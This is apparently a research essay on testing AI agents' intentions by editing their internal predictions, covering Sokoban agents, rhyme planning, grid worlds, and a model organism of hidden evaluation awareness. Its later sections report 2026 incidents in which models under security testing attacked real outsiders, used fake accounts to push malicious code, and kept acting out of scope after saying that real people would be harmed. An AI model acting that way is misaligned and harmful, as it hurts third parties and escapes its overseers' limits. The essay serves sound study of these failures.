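The trained directions clearly worked better than the random ones, but the random ones had more effect than their averages indicate. For walking routes at layer 3, the success rates of the five sets of random directions had a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so some sets must have succeeded often. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it.

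Most of these edits changed a planned action. The prediction "the agent will enter this square from the left" describes the agent's own behaviour. The prediction "a box will leave this square to the right" is closer to an outcome because it describes a change in the world, but it also specifies the push that causes the change. If an edit makes the agent expect a different push, the agent will make a different push regardless of its goal for the box.

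Some of the effect may not have required a plan. The team reapplied the "never" marks at every step, so when the agent stood beside a marked square, the edit could have blocked its next move. Without these marks, the edits succeeded less often, and the drop was much larger for walking routes than for box routes. The 98.8 percent result therefore depended heavily on closing off the short route.

The result of another experiment is harder to explain as the edit directly causing a particular move. It used 200 levels in which one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. The agent normally pushes the first box straight onto its target, which blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible to solve. Without extra time to think, it solved none of the levels. The team then edited the agent's internal representation of only the square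 at the corridor's entrance, so that it represented the agent later stepping through that square. When they made this edit at layer 2, the agent usually pushed the box out of the way and solved the level.

The edit specified only that the network would walk through a certain square, but it also changed where the network pushed the box. The push apparently changed because of its consequence, since the network had to register in some form that a box on that square would be in the way. At the same layer, editing the planned push directly worked no better than a random edit, so the network seems to detect such conflicts at one stage and revise its box routes at another.

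Bush and colleagues also changed the board itself by removing a wall in the middle of a level, which opened a shorter route. In some levels the agent changed its plan to use the gap, and in others it kept to the longer route. Without the probes, an experimenter might have thought the agent preferred the longer route, when in fact it had not updated its plan after the wall was removed.

### Almost perfect control of the next step

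In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a separately trained network of the same general design. They found, without needing probes, that individual channels, each a grid with one number for every square, represent movement in a particular direction. Some channels represent where boxes will move, others represent where the agent will walk, and a few represent only the next action, which they extract from the longer route. A final set of channels copies that action across the whole board, where the output stage reads it.

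The team edited each group of channels in 10,000 situations and counted how often the agent took the different action they had chosen.

| Channels edited | Agent took the chosen action |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement only | 86.3% |
| Agent movement only | 53.2% |

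Edits to the next-action channels give the strongest control over the agent but reveal the least about its aims. By the time these channels are active, the network has turned its plan into a single step, and changing that step is like replacing the log agent's command just before it runs. The effect is entirely direct, as the previous section uses the term. A researcher who tried every location in a network and reported the one with the largest effect would tend to pick a location like this.

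The movement channels are further from the output, but an 88.1 percent score doesn't show that the agent was responding to an expected result. The score measures only the next step, which a movement channel can change through its value at the square where the agent or box already is. The agent-movement score is low partly because the team included situations where the agent was pushing a box, and the agent-movement channels matter only when it isn't.

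Another test shows more directly that the network uses the routes over time. The team erased the information a group of channels carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent when they did this to the 59 channels that hold routes, and by 10.5 percent when they did it to the other 37. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels still caused a 41.3 percent fall, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

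A smaller experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues suggests that saving steps is a correlate of the agent's choices rather than its aim, although the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes and its training penalised every step. They built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and started the network with both planned to within two squares of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares to plan on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter one.

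The network's choice of route depended on how soon and how strongly a planned route reached the target. Short routes usually reach it first because the network extends its plans by about a square at a time. Saving steps would then be a side effect of how the network plans, at least in this level. The network appears to have no separate prediction of a route's length that an experimenter could edit. Judging by behaviour alone would have been misleading here, as it was for the CoinRun agents that seemed to be pursuing the coin.

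The closest test of a predicted consequence in this network involved dead ends. When a planned route runs into a wall, the network puts negative values at the wall, and these spread back along the route and erase it. The team forced the values to be positive, as if the route could continue. This stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1 percent of cases in channels for distant moves, compared with 48.9 percent in channels for moves in the near future. In one level, the network then planned a route through the wall. The negative values had been causing it to drop dead-end routes, and it kept them once those values were gone. However, the team measured success by changes in the plan rather than by which of two available actions the agent took.

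### An experiment that would guarantee an outcome

None of these experiments makes a network expect an outcome regardless of what the network does, and then leaves it free to choose between actions. Such an experiment could be run in Sokoban.

Suppose a box blocks a corridor that leads to a second box and a second target. The agent can push the blocking box right, onto target T, or up into a recess where it will be stuck. The whole route takes 20 steps if the agent pushes right and 16 if it pushes up. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied was trained with a reward of 1 for each box on a target, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for each step. Ignoring any steps after the second target is full, the agent should push right, because that scores 1 + 1 + 10 − 2 = 10 and pushing up scores 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

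Now suppose the agent expects T to be filled either way. Pushing right still scores 10, but pushing up scores 1 + 1 + 10 − 1.6 = 10.4. An agent that pushed right in order to fill T should switch to pushing up, while one that has merely learned to push boxes towards any target it sees should keep pushing right.

| Edit to what the agent expects | Wants T filled | Pushes boxes towards targets by habit |
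|---|---|---|
| No edit | Right | Right |
| T will be filled whichever way it pushes | Up | Right |
| Pushing right will not fill T | Up | Right |
| The second target will be filled anyway (control) | Right | Right |

Targets never fill themselves in ordinary Sokoban, so nothing in training would have led existing networks to represent this possibility. One could copy the activations at a target square T from a board where a box is already on T, but that would change the network's representation of the current board. The networks also plan backwards from empty targets, so the route to T might disappear only because T was no longer available as a starting point for planning.

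A better version would train a new agent on levels with a conveyor that sometimes delivers a spare box to a target. In other levels, the conveyor would remove any box the agent pushes there. A switch on the edge of the board would show which rule applies. The agent would then have a reason to make separate predictions about what happens to T if it pushes right and if it pushes up, and the experimenter could train a probe for each.

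The patch would use a level with the conveyor on as the donor and the same level with it off as the recipient. The experimenter would copy only the activations that carry the prediction about T, then record the agent's first push, before later board states can correct the edited prediction. In an ordinary donor level the agent would push up, so the patch might copy that decision along with the prediction. To avoid this, the experimenter would use a donor level in which the upward route takes 24 steps, like the slow cache in the log case. Pushing up would then score only 12 − 2.4 = 9.6, so the agent would still push right in the donor level.

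The experimenter would first have to check that the agent pushes up when the conveyor is running. Saving four steps is worth only 0.4 points, and the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied didn't seem to take the number of steps into account. If the new agent didn't either, it would push right even when it predicted that T would be filled, so the experimenter couldn't learn why it pushed the box from seeing the same choice after the edit. Making the upward route much shorter, so that its plan also forms sooner, should make the agent more likely to switch to it when the conveyor is running.

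## Results from language models

An experimenter can use the rules of chess and Sokoban to work out what each move will lead to. No such rules fix the result of writing one word instead of another, so researchers have looked for texts in which a later word constrains the earlier ones, such as rhyming verse.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had linked some of the model's patterns of activation, called features, to particular meanings. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit". This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes in advance, rather than writing most of the line and only then looking for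 one.

They then weakened these features and strengthened one for "green". The last word of the line changed, but only if they made the edit at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases.

The change to the earlier words matters most for intention. Claude seems to have written "like a" partly because those words could lead to "rabbit". But the predicted outcome is the model's own later text. "This line will end in 'rabbit'" is a plan, so editing it doesn't show the plan's purpose. To find out whether Claude chose the earlier words for the sake of a rhyme, an experimenter could make it expect a rhyme whatever it wrote, perhaps because an editor would replace the last word. If Claude then stopped choosing words that lead to "rabbit",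 getting a rhyme was part of the reason for the earlier words.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary steering can also change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many other models. Ma and Rui then compared where 14 models from three families store the information in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). They patched activations from a donor prompt into a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, using pairs such as "fright" and "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the donor's word. In one successful case, a line beginning "and hoped that" ended with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table shows results for four of the models when all layers were patched at once.

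| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of every family, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at that position. In that model, patching the last word changed the rhyme in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Patching the line break at a single layer worked best at layer 33, where 63 percent of lines took the donor's rhyme, though with only five pairs of prompts the 95 percent interval runs from 48 to 78 percent.

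The high numbers for the last word are weak evidence of planning. Patching that word in an early layer is much like changing it in the prompt, and a model without a plan could attend to it when producing the rhyme. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the line break may encode a sound to match rather than a specific word. Ma and Rui counted rhymes but, unlike Anthropic, didn't measure whether the words before the rhyme changed to fit it.

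### Moving the goal in a grid world

A move through a grid at least has a result outside the model's own text. Arghal and colleagues patched gpt-oss-20b, the model that made detours to a useless key in their grid world. They paired each grid with a version in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. They kept a pair only if the two grids shared no best move and the model chose a best move in both, so poor navigation couldn't explain a failed patch.

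The team tried patching in four places: the text of the whole grid, only the squares that differed, the tokens just before the reasoning and the tokens just before the action. Patching layers 7, 15 and 23 separately didn't change the action in any of 456 runs. Patching all layers together changed the action every time at the grid's tokens or just before the action, but not elsewhere. In 144 control runs, where the best action was the same in both versions, patching never changed the action.

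A successful patch of all layers provides little evidence about how the model uses the goal's position, because a patch that wide either gives the model the donor's whole grid or can copy the donor's decision.

The failures are also hard to interpret. A patch at layer 15 leaves the lower layers unchanged, and information about the original grid may already have reached later tokens through them. The model can also attend to its earlier reasoning, which still describes the original grid, just before it acts. After reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, as Arghal and colleagues note, so a patch could shift the log-odds substantially without changing the move.

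Single-layer patches can fail on much simpler tasks. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, had a Llama model translate English words into Spanish and a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense. The donor prompt contained ten correct examples, and the recipient prompt contained the same examples with their answers shuffled. Copying the last token's activation from the donor to the recipient at a single layer had less than 2 percent of the effect of copying it at that layer and every later one. The later layers probably kept attending to the shuffled examples and undid the patch.

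### A decision halfway through the reasoning

A team with some of the same members published *The belief-action gap in language model agents* in October 2026. They used the same model in a grid with a key and a locked door, and interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points to make it choose a move immediately. In the median decision, the favoured move stopped changing 49 percent of the way through the reasoning. Before it settled, the favoured move switched six times on average. The tool-calling models described earlier often decided before writing anything, so an experimenter can't assume that choices settle halfway through the reasoning in other settings.

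In 753 of 1,276 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence in the written reasoning where the model committed to its final move. The model's preference had almost always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. An experimenter who waited until just before that sentence to edit a prediction would therefore usually be too late.

The team also tried to redirect the model's move partway through its reasoning, either by editing the activations of up to 12 of the most recent reasoning tokens or by changing the text.

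| Change | How often the model chose the intended move |
|---|---|
| Steering towards that move | 3.6% |
| Steering in a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replacing a small part of the activations with a donor's | 0% |
| Replacing all the activations at those tokens in one layer | 20.8% at the best layer |
| Adding a sentence that called that move correct | 62.5% to 100% |

The added sentence worked every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the favoured move in 9.6 percent of cases. In another experiment, the team combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from a different decision. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally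 made on that grid.

The researchers had chosen those 12 tokens because a probe could read from them how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. The tokens may have carried little information about which move it favoured, which could explain why the steering failed. The researchers also had no steering direction known to work in this model, so they couldn't check whether the method could succeed at all.

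Steering towards a move could not have shown intention even if it had worked, but its failure matters for tests that change predictions. If steering directly towards a move doesn't work at a given site, an unsuccessful attempt to change a prediction there is almost no evidence about the model's reasons.

The text experiments have a similar limitation. Inserting a sentence that describes a move as correct gives the model a decision, and transplanted reasoning contains both beliefs and decisions. A better test of the log agent would replace only a sentence about a consequence, such as "the backup doesn't cover these logs", before the agent has named an action.

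The study also compared the model's moves with its answers to questions about the grid. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly said, when asked separately, that a wall blocked that direction. When its favoured move changed during the reasoning, the accuracy of its answers about the current state of the grid changed in only 14 of 682 cases. The model may not have used those facts when it chose, or it may have considered the same facts throughout but changed how much weight it gave them.

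### How to read a null result

Suppose an experimenter tries to remove the log agent's prediction that the record will disappear, and the agent deletes the logs anyway. The loss of the record may have been a side effect, but there are at least five other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Follow-up | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The edit was in the wrong place | Repeat it at other layers and tokens | It works somewhere else |
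| The network holds several copies of the prediction | Edit several places together | Only the joint edit works |
| The edit was too weak | Try a range of strengths and record log-odds | The preference shifts steadily until the choice changes |
| The agent had already decided | Make the edit earlier and let the agent continue | Early edits work and late ones don't |
| The agent relied on its written reasoning | Rewrite the sentence that states the prediction | The edit works once the text agrees with it |
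| The choice doesn't depend on the prediction | Edit the prediction about free space in the same way | That edit changes the action, but the record edit still doesn't |

The rhyme results show that an experimenter could easily patch the wrong place. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can detect the coming rhyme at the line break, so it is a natural place to patch. Someone who patched only there would conclude that the rhyme had no influence on the line, although patching the last word of the previous line usually changes the line.

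An edit to one component can fail when the information is spread across several. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect at Gemma-3-27B's line break to five attention heads. Patching any one of them had no measurable effect, nor did patching the three that attended most strongly to the rhyme word. Patching all five changed the rhyme in 46 percent of lines. The effect didn't grow gradually with each extra head, so an experimenter who stopped at three would have missed it. For the log agent, a joint edit should use the donor with the slow cache, so that the edit can't succeed by copying the decision.

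A stronger edit can reveal an effect that a weaker one missed, but the result may be harder to interpret. In the translation and past-tense tasks, Shih and colleagues found that steering had little effect when its size matched the natural difference between donor and recipient. In Llama, the vectors that worked were 26 times as large as the median natural difference and produced 82 percent of the effect of patching every remaining layer. In Qwen, they were 77 times as large and produced 54 percent of the effect. If the log agent changed its action only under an edit that large, the experimenter would have found a way to control it, but not necessarily the reason for its original choice.

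Steering in both directions can also help test whether an internal representation controls behavior. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tests whether a Gemma model's gambling depends on whether an earlier result is settled or still exists only on paper. The researchers found a direction that separated the two descriptions and steered the model both ways along it. If the direction controlled risk-taking, steering in opposite ways should have had opposite effects, but it didn't. At one strength, the average bet rose by 7.22 while the median change was zero, so a minority of cases must have produced the rise. The direction therefore probably doesn't control risk-taking, though the model may represent the same distinction in another form.

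The effects of timing and written reasoning are hard to separate, because a late edit usually has more text counteracting it. The experimenter could make the same edit early and late, each time with and without the sentence in the reasoning that says the record will disappear. If the edit works early and fails late whether or not the sentence is there, the agent had probably decided by the later point. If the edit works at both points but only without the sentence, the agent was relying on the sentence.

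The last explanation, that the choice doesn't depend on the prediction, becomes more likely as the experimenter rules out the others. How much more likely depends on how well the method works. Let s be the probability that the edit changes the action of an agent that intended the outcome, and f the probability that it changes the action of an agent that didn't. After an unchanged action,

new odds of intention = old odds × (1 − s) / (1 − f).

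Here s is the probability that changing the prediction changes the action if the model intended the outcome, and f is the same probability if it didn't. If s is 0.9 and f is 0.05, an unchanged action lowers the probability of intention from 50 percent to about 10 percent. In the grid world, the steering direction and its random control both had a success rate of 0.036. If s and f both equal that rate, an unchanged action leaves the probability of intention at 50 percent. Researchers can estimate s and f only by trying the method on models whose reasons they already know.

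### Models with a known answer

Training a model to use a particular piece of information is one way to get a known answer. Shih and colleagues trained a Qwen model to read a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. The team edited the activations at the token for the current bit to represent the opposite value, but left the written text unchanged.

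The model's next bit followed from the edited value in 80 percent of cases in one version of the task and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent for random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. The edit had therefore supplied a value that the model computed with, rather than inserting an answer. The model followed the edit even though the text still showed the old bit, so a written statement doesn't always override an edit.

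These conditions were unusually favourable because the training gave the bit a fixed place in the text and the experimenters knew the exact rule for the next state. In an ordinary agent, the experimenter has to find the prediction first and can't calculate what the agent should do once the prediction has changed.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary conditions. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. Further training discouraged the model from mentioning tests or the symbol in its reasoning. They then told the model in a prompt that it belonged to this family. Because the symbol is meant to depend on the model's belief that it is being tested, researchers can check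 whether a method detects that dependence.

The team changed the belief either by telling the model in the prompt that it wasn't being evaluated or by steering its activations from "evaluation" towards "deployment", meaning ordinary use. The table shows how often the symbol appeared.

| Questions | No change | Told it isn't being evaluated | Steered towards deployment | Share of symbols that steering removed |
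|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 0.1% | 90.6% | 9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 0.5% | 79.1% | 21% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 0.9% | 37.9% | 40% |
| WildChat (real users' requests) | 14.8% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 94% |

If the symbol depends on the belief, the last column estimates s. An experimenter who tested only exam questions would still see the symbol about nine times in ten and might wrongly conclude that the belief had little effect on it. On users' requests, the same method would detect the dependence nearly every time.

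Most of that difference comes from how likely the model was to produce the symbol before steering. Steering lowered the symbol's log-odds, calculated from the overall rates, by about 3.5 on the exam questions and 2.9 on users' requests. The effect was at least as strong on the exam questions, but the symbol was so likely there that it usually appeared anyway. This is a good reason to test for intention on cases where the agent's choice is close.

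The manipulation check would be unreliable in this model. Donnelly and colleagues tried three kinds of method for reading the belief from activations from before the symbol appeared: probes, a method that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. The best versions had median scores of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 respectively across four benchmarks, where guessing gives 0.5. On the reasoning problems, knowing only whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" gave a score of 0.97. A probe trained on the symbol might do better, but it could be detecting the decision to write the symbol rather than the belief behind it.

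The known answer is also less certain than it sounds. The symbol appeared mostly on prompts where the original model tended to remark that it was seeing a test question, and was slightly less common where the original model had remarked on the tester's motives. On two sets of tasks that involved tool use, the symbol appeared in at most 6.3 percent of runs, even when the model was told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. The model may not have believed this, or the trained behaviour may not extend to such tasks. These tasks are the most similar to the log case, so a score from exam questions may not apply to it.

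To estimate f, researchers would need a second model that behaves the same way for a different reason. In the log case, they could reward one agent for erasing records of its mistakes and another only for freeing space, training both on episodes that teach them to delete the logs. The CoinRun agents show that rewarding an outcome doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue it, so the researchers would first have to check both agents on episodes where erasing the record and freeing space require different actions. Somebody who didn't know which agent was which would then apply the test to both.

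### Predictions about events in the world

Few experiments have tried to change the effects a language model expects its action to have in the world. None seems to have changed such a prediction, confirmed the change with a separate measurement, and then given the model a choice that would reveal its reason for acting.

The car-wash questions that Li, Krishnan and Padman studied come close to this test, since someone who walks to the car wash will arrive without the car. But the patch that moved Qwen3-14B towards recommending driving came from a prompt stating that the car has to be there. The patch may have carried that requirement without any prediction about where the car would end up. The model was also giving advice rather than acting.

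Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B's confidence in its answers, which is more like changing a predicted result. They prompted the model to decline a question if no option was clearly correct, in order to avoid an error, and it declined more often when steering lowered its confidence. "If I answer, I will be wrong" is a prediction about what answering will lead to, but whether the answer is correct is a fact about the question rather than an event that answering causes.

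The steering direction may also have contained part of the decision, because the team built it from differences in how strongly the model preferred answering to declining.

An earlier phase of the same study could provide a cleaner test. In that phase, the models answered the questions with no option to decline. GPT-4o's confidence there was a much better predictor of which questions it later declined than question difficulty was, and it declined about half the time when its confidence was 77 percent. A steering direction built from that phase in Gemma couldn't include a decision to decline, because declining wasn't yet possible. If steering with it still changed how often Gemma declined, that would be stronger evidence that Gemma declines because it expects to be wrong.

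## A security incident tested by changing the stated facts

In July 2026, an AI model under test attacked real people outside the test. Two organisations have since tested whether such incidents depend on what the model expects to happen, by changing the text the model read rather than its activations.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could break into simulated computer networks. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. AISI had deliberately left the models connected to the internet and turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. In August, AISI disclosed that models had acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

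In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a software project maintained by a developer who had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for approval. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model had already tried permitted methods without success and hadn't properly checked whether the project had any connection to its target. The developer never accepted the code, and the attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

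Mythos 5 called the people it was deceiving "personas", as if the organisers had invented them. So it may have attacked only because it predicted that no real person would be harmed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute's researchers didn't yet know how far the model had believed this. If that is why it attacked, the model should stop once it expects to harm a real person.

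### Editing the summary

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). During a very long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from the summary alone. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They wrote 16 further edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. For example, one edit described the maintainer's account as older than the exercise, and another added a warning that the attack would affect real people.

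The team tested nine versions of the summary, with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 edits, and ran the model 25 times on each. Each run lasted up to 50 turns, and another model made up realistic results for the commands, so nothing reached the internet. The team counted a run as a continued attack if the model carried out, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the attack was in scope (within the limits of the exercise).

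After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking as often as before, and with all 16 edits it continued in all 25 runs. When the team added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The samples are small, so the 95 percent interval for the last result runs from about 3 to 31 percent, but the drop from 25 runs to 3 is much too large to be chance.

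Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often continued attacking in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but it mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which may be why it held back.

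The team left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake won't expect real harm, whatever its summary contains, so editing the summary can't test the explanation. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Astra described the results of its commands as fabricated in 89 percent of runs. It tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 32 percent, compared with 60 percent for Mythos 5 and at most 8 percent for the other six models.

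### Bad arguments for carrying on

When the team asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent or a planted target because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers keep such files. It also argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the organisers must have put the maintainer there. That argument assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

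The team found 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect the motive was to complete the assigned task, though they describe their evidence about the cause as indirect.

Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. This is a better reason to suspect bias than the one-sidedness is, because the maintainer was real, and a model arguing for that conclusion had good evidence and less need for bad arguments.

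### What the continued attacks rule out

Suppose the model weighs up the attack as the log agent weighed up its deletions. Let F be the value it places on completing the task, and Δ how much it thinks the attack raises its chance of doing so. Let c be the cost in effort, q the probability that a real person will be harmed, and d how much the model dislikes that harm. It attacks when

Δ × F > c + q × d.

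If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, then q was low and d was high, and raising q should have stopped it. It carried on, so either q stayed low while it acted or d was too small to stop it.

That doesn't show that the model wanted to harm anyone. Suppose F is 10, Δ is 0.3 and c is 1. Even if the model is certain of harm, it attacks whenever d is below 2. A model that slightly dislikes the harm (d = 1), one that doesn't care (d = 0) and one that wants it (d = −1) would all attack. Only the last would intend the harm, which would be a side effect for the other two.

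Mythos 5 also attacked in the versions with few or no edits, where it usually didn't say that the attack would harm a real person. This is some evidence that it didn't need the prospect of harm as a reason to attack. But it attacked so consistently in every version that the experiment couldn't have detected a moderate change in how inclined it was to attack.

One of the 16 edits makes the result harder to interpret because it stated that the attack could not lead to the flag. If Mythos 5 had believed this, Δ would have been zero and the task would have given it no reason to continue. Taken at face value, the 25 continued attacks are therefore also evidence against the flag being the aim.

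More likely, the model didn't retain the edited facts. The team asked it the same questions after each turn of the 25 runs with all 16 edits. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 more often answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack was helping with the task. New evidence doesn't seem to have caused this. Opus 5 reviewed the results of the model's commands and judged that they counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and supported a link in only 1. The edited summary also still listed further steps of the attack under the model's plans, so the model may simply have resumed the attack.

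### Two missing comparisons

To test whether the model aimed to cause harm, an experimenter would need to guarantee that the assigned task would succeed without the attack. The experimenter could write in the summary that another session has found the flag and will submit it when time runs out, whatever this model does. A model that was attacking to get the flag would then have no reason to continue, but one that wanted to hurt the maintainer still would.

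The experimenter would also need a version of the summary in which the attack can't harm anyone but still helps with the task. It could say that the project is an abandoned copy with no human users, but that a machine in the exercise still installs software from it. If the model then dropped the attack, the harm was probably part of its reason for attacking. This test works best when the flag alone barely justifies the effort of the attack. Otherwise, a model that wants both the flag and the harm will continue for the flag.

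The table shows what four explanations predict, assuming that the model accepts each edit and that getting the flag makes the attack worthwhile if nobody gets hurt.

| What the model expects | Wants the flag, but wouldn't harm a real person | Wants the flag and gives harm little or no weight | Wants only to harm the maintainer | Continues whatever it has started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack harms a real person and helps with the task | Stops | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
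| The task will succeed without the attack | Stops | Stops | Attacks | Attacks |
| The attack harms nobody but helps with the task | Attacks | Attacks | Stops | Attacks |
| The attack harms a real person but can't help with the task | Stops | Stops | Attacks | Attacks |

Järviniemi and colleagues' version with all 16 edits combines the first and last rows, so it can't separate the effect of expecting harm from the effect of expecting no progress. Running each edit alone would help separate them. Starting earlier, before the model has created any fake accounts, would help test whether the model is merely continuing what it has started, because such a model should then behave differently.

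### Anthropic's experiments on other incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. The test developers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it.

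Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real and reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to this plan. The share of runs in which it said that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of runs, much as it did without the evidence. This test is more sensitive than the one with the edited summaries, because a rate of 45 percent has room to rise or fall.

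When Anthropic instead added a line stating unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22 percent of runs, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package. It would have had no reason to do this if it had wanted to harm real people, so the search suggests that it wanted the flag and preferred to avoid harm once it was sure that harm would follow.

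The two edits are consistent with each other. In the earlier example, where the attack is worth 2 after subtracting the effort, a model with d = 3 continues until q exceeds two thirds. Evidence that leads the model to write "this might be real" may leave q below that threshold, while a definite statement raises q above it.

It is less clear why Järviniemi and colleagues' equally direct statements failed. The two experiments used different tasks, but timing may also have mattered. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came last in its context, but only 40 percent of the time when it came three turns earlier. Järviniemi and colleagues put their statements in a long summary and then watched for up to 50 turns, which gave the model more time to return to its plan.

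Another incident shows that harm and permission need separate tests. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. When asked, the model usually said that the company was real but that it had permission to access the system. It accessed the company's system in 69 percent of runs, and in 67 percent after a record was added showing that the company was years old. A notice that access was forbidden lowered this to 23 percent, and a direct message from the operator lowered it to zero. Telling a model that its target is simulated can change its beliefs about both harm and permission, because attacking a simulated target harms nobody and is probably permitted. The experimenter should therefore keep the statement about permission the same in the comparison where nobody can be harmed.

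Anthropic also ran a test similar to the comparison where success is guaranteed. An internal research model's assigned target had shut down, and the model later attacked other organisations. Anthropic reran the model with instructions that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. It quit every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. When restarted from a later point, where it was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40 percent of runs. The model seems to have been searching for new targets because it felt bound to finish the task, or at least it behaved as if it did. But it hadn't attacked any other organisation by either point, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have abandoned an attack in progress.

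Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it found no sign of goals beyond those tasks. In October, it published a separate analysis of the institute's incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic rated that incident about as serious as Mythos 5's earlier one. Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed to newer models' better behaviour, while the institute can't rule out that those models recognised the test.

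METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is also reviewing the incidents. The institute is sharing its transcripts with METR, and Anthropic has agreed to provide transcripts and access to staff for at least eight weeks. Neither the institute's report nor Anthropic's includes METR's conclusions.

### Do the answers show what the model believed?

Järviniemi and colleagues measured Mythos 5's expectations by asking about them in separate conversations. Its answers show what it concludes when a question prompts it to think about harm, but it may not have considered harm at all while attacking. Across the models that attacked, only 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

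The mismatch between answers and actions therefore has at least two explanations. The model may have predicted the harm during the attack but given it too little weight. Or it may have predicted the harm only when asked, like the agent in the grid world that walked into walls it could correctly describe. In the inequality, d is too small in the first case and q is too low in the second. Training a model to care more about harm would address the first problem but might not help much with the second, where the model needs to check who will be affected before it acts.

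Anthropic found a similar gap between what Mythos 5 could recognise and what it recognised while working. When separate copies of the model saw each command's result in isolation, they judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1 percent of its actions.

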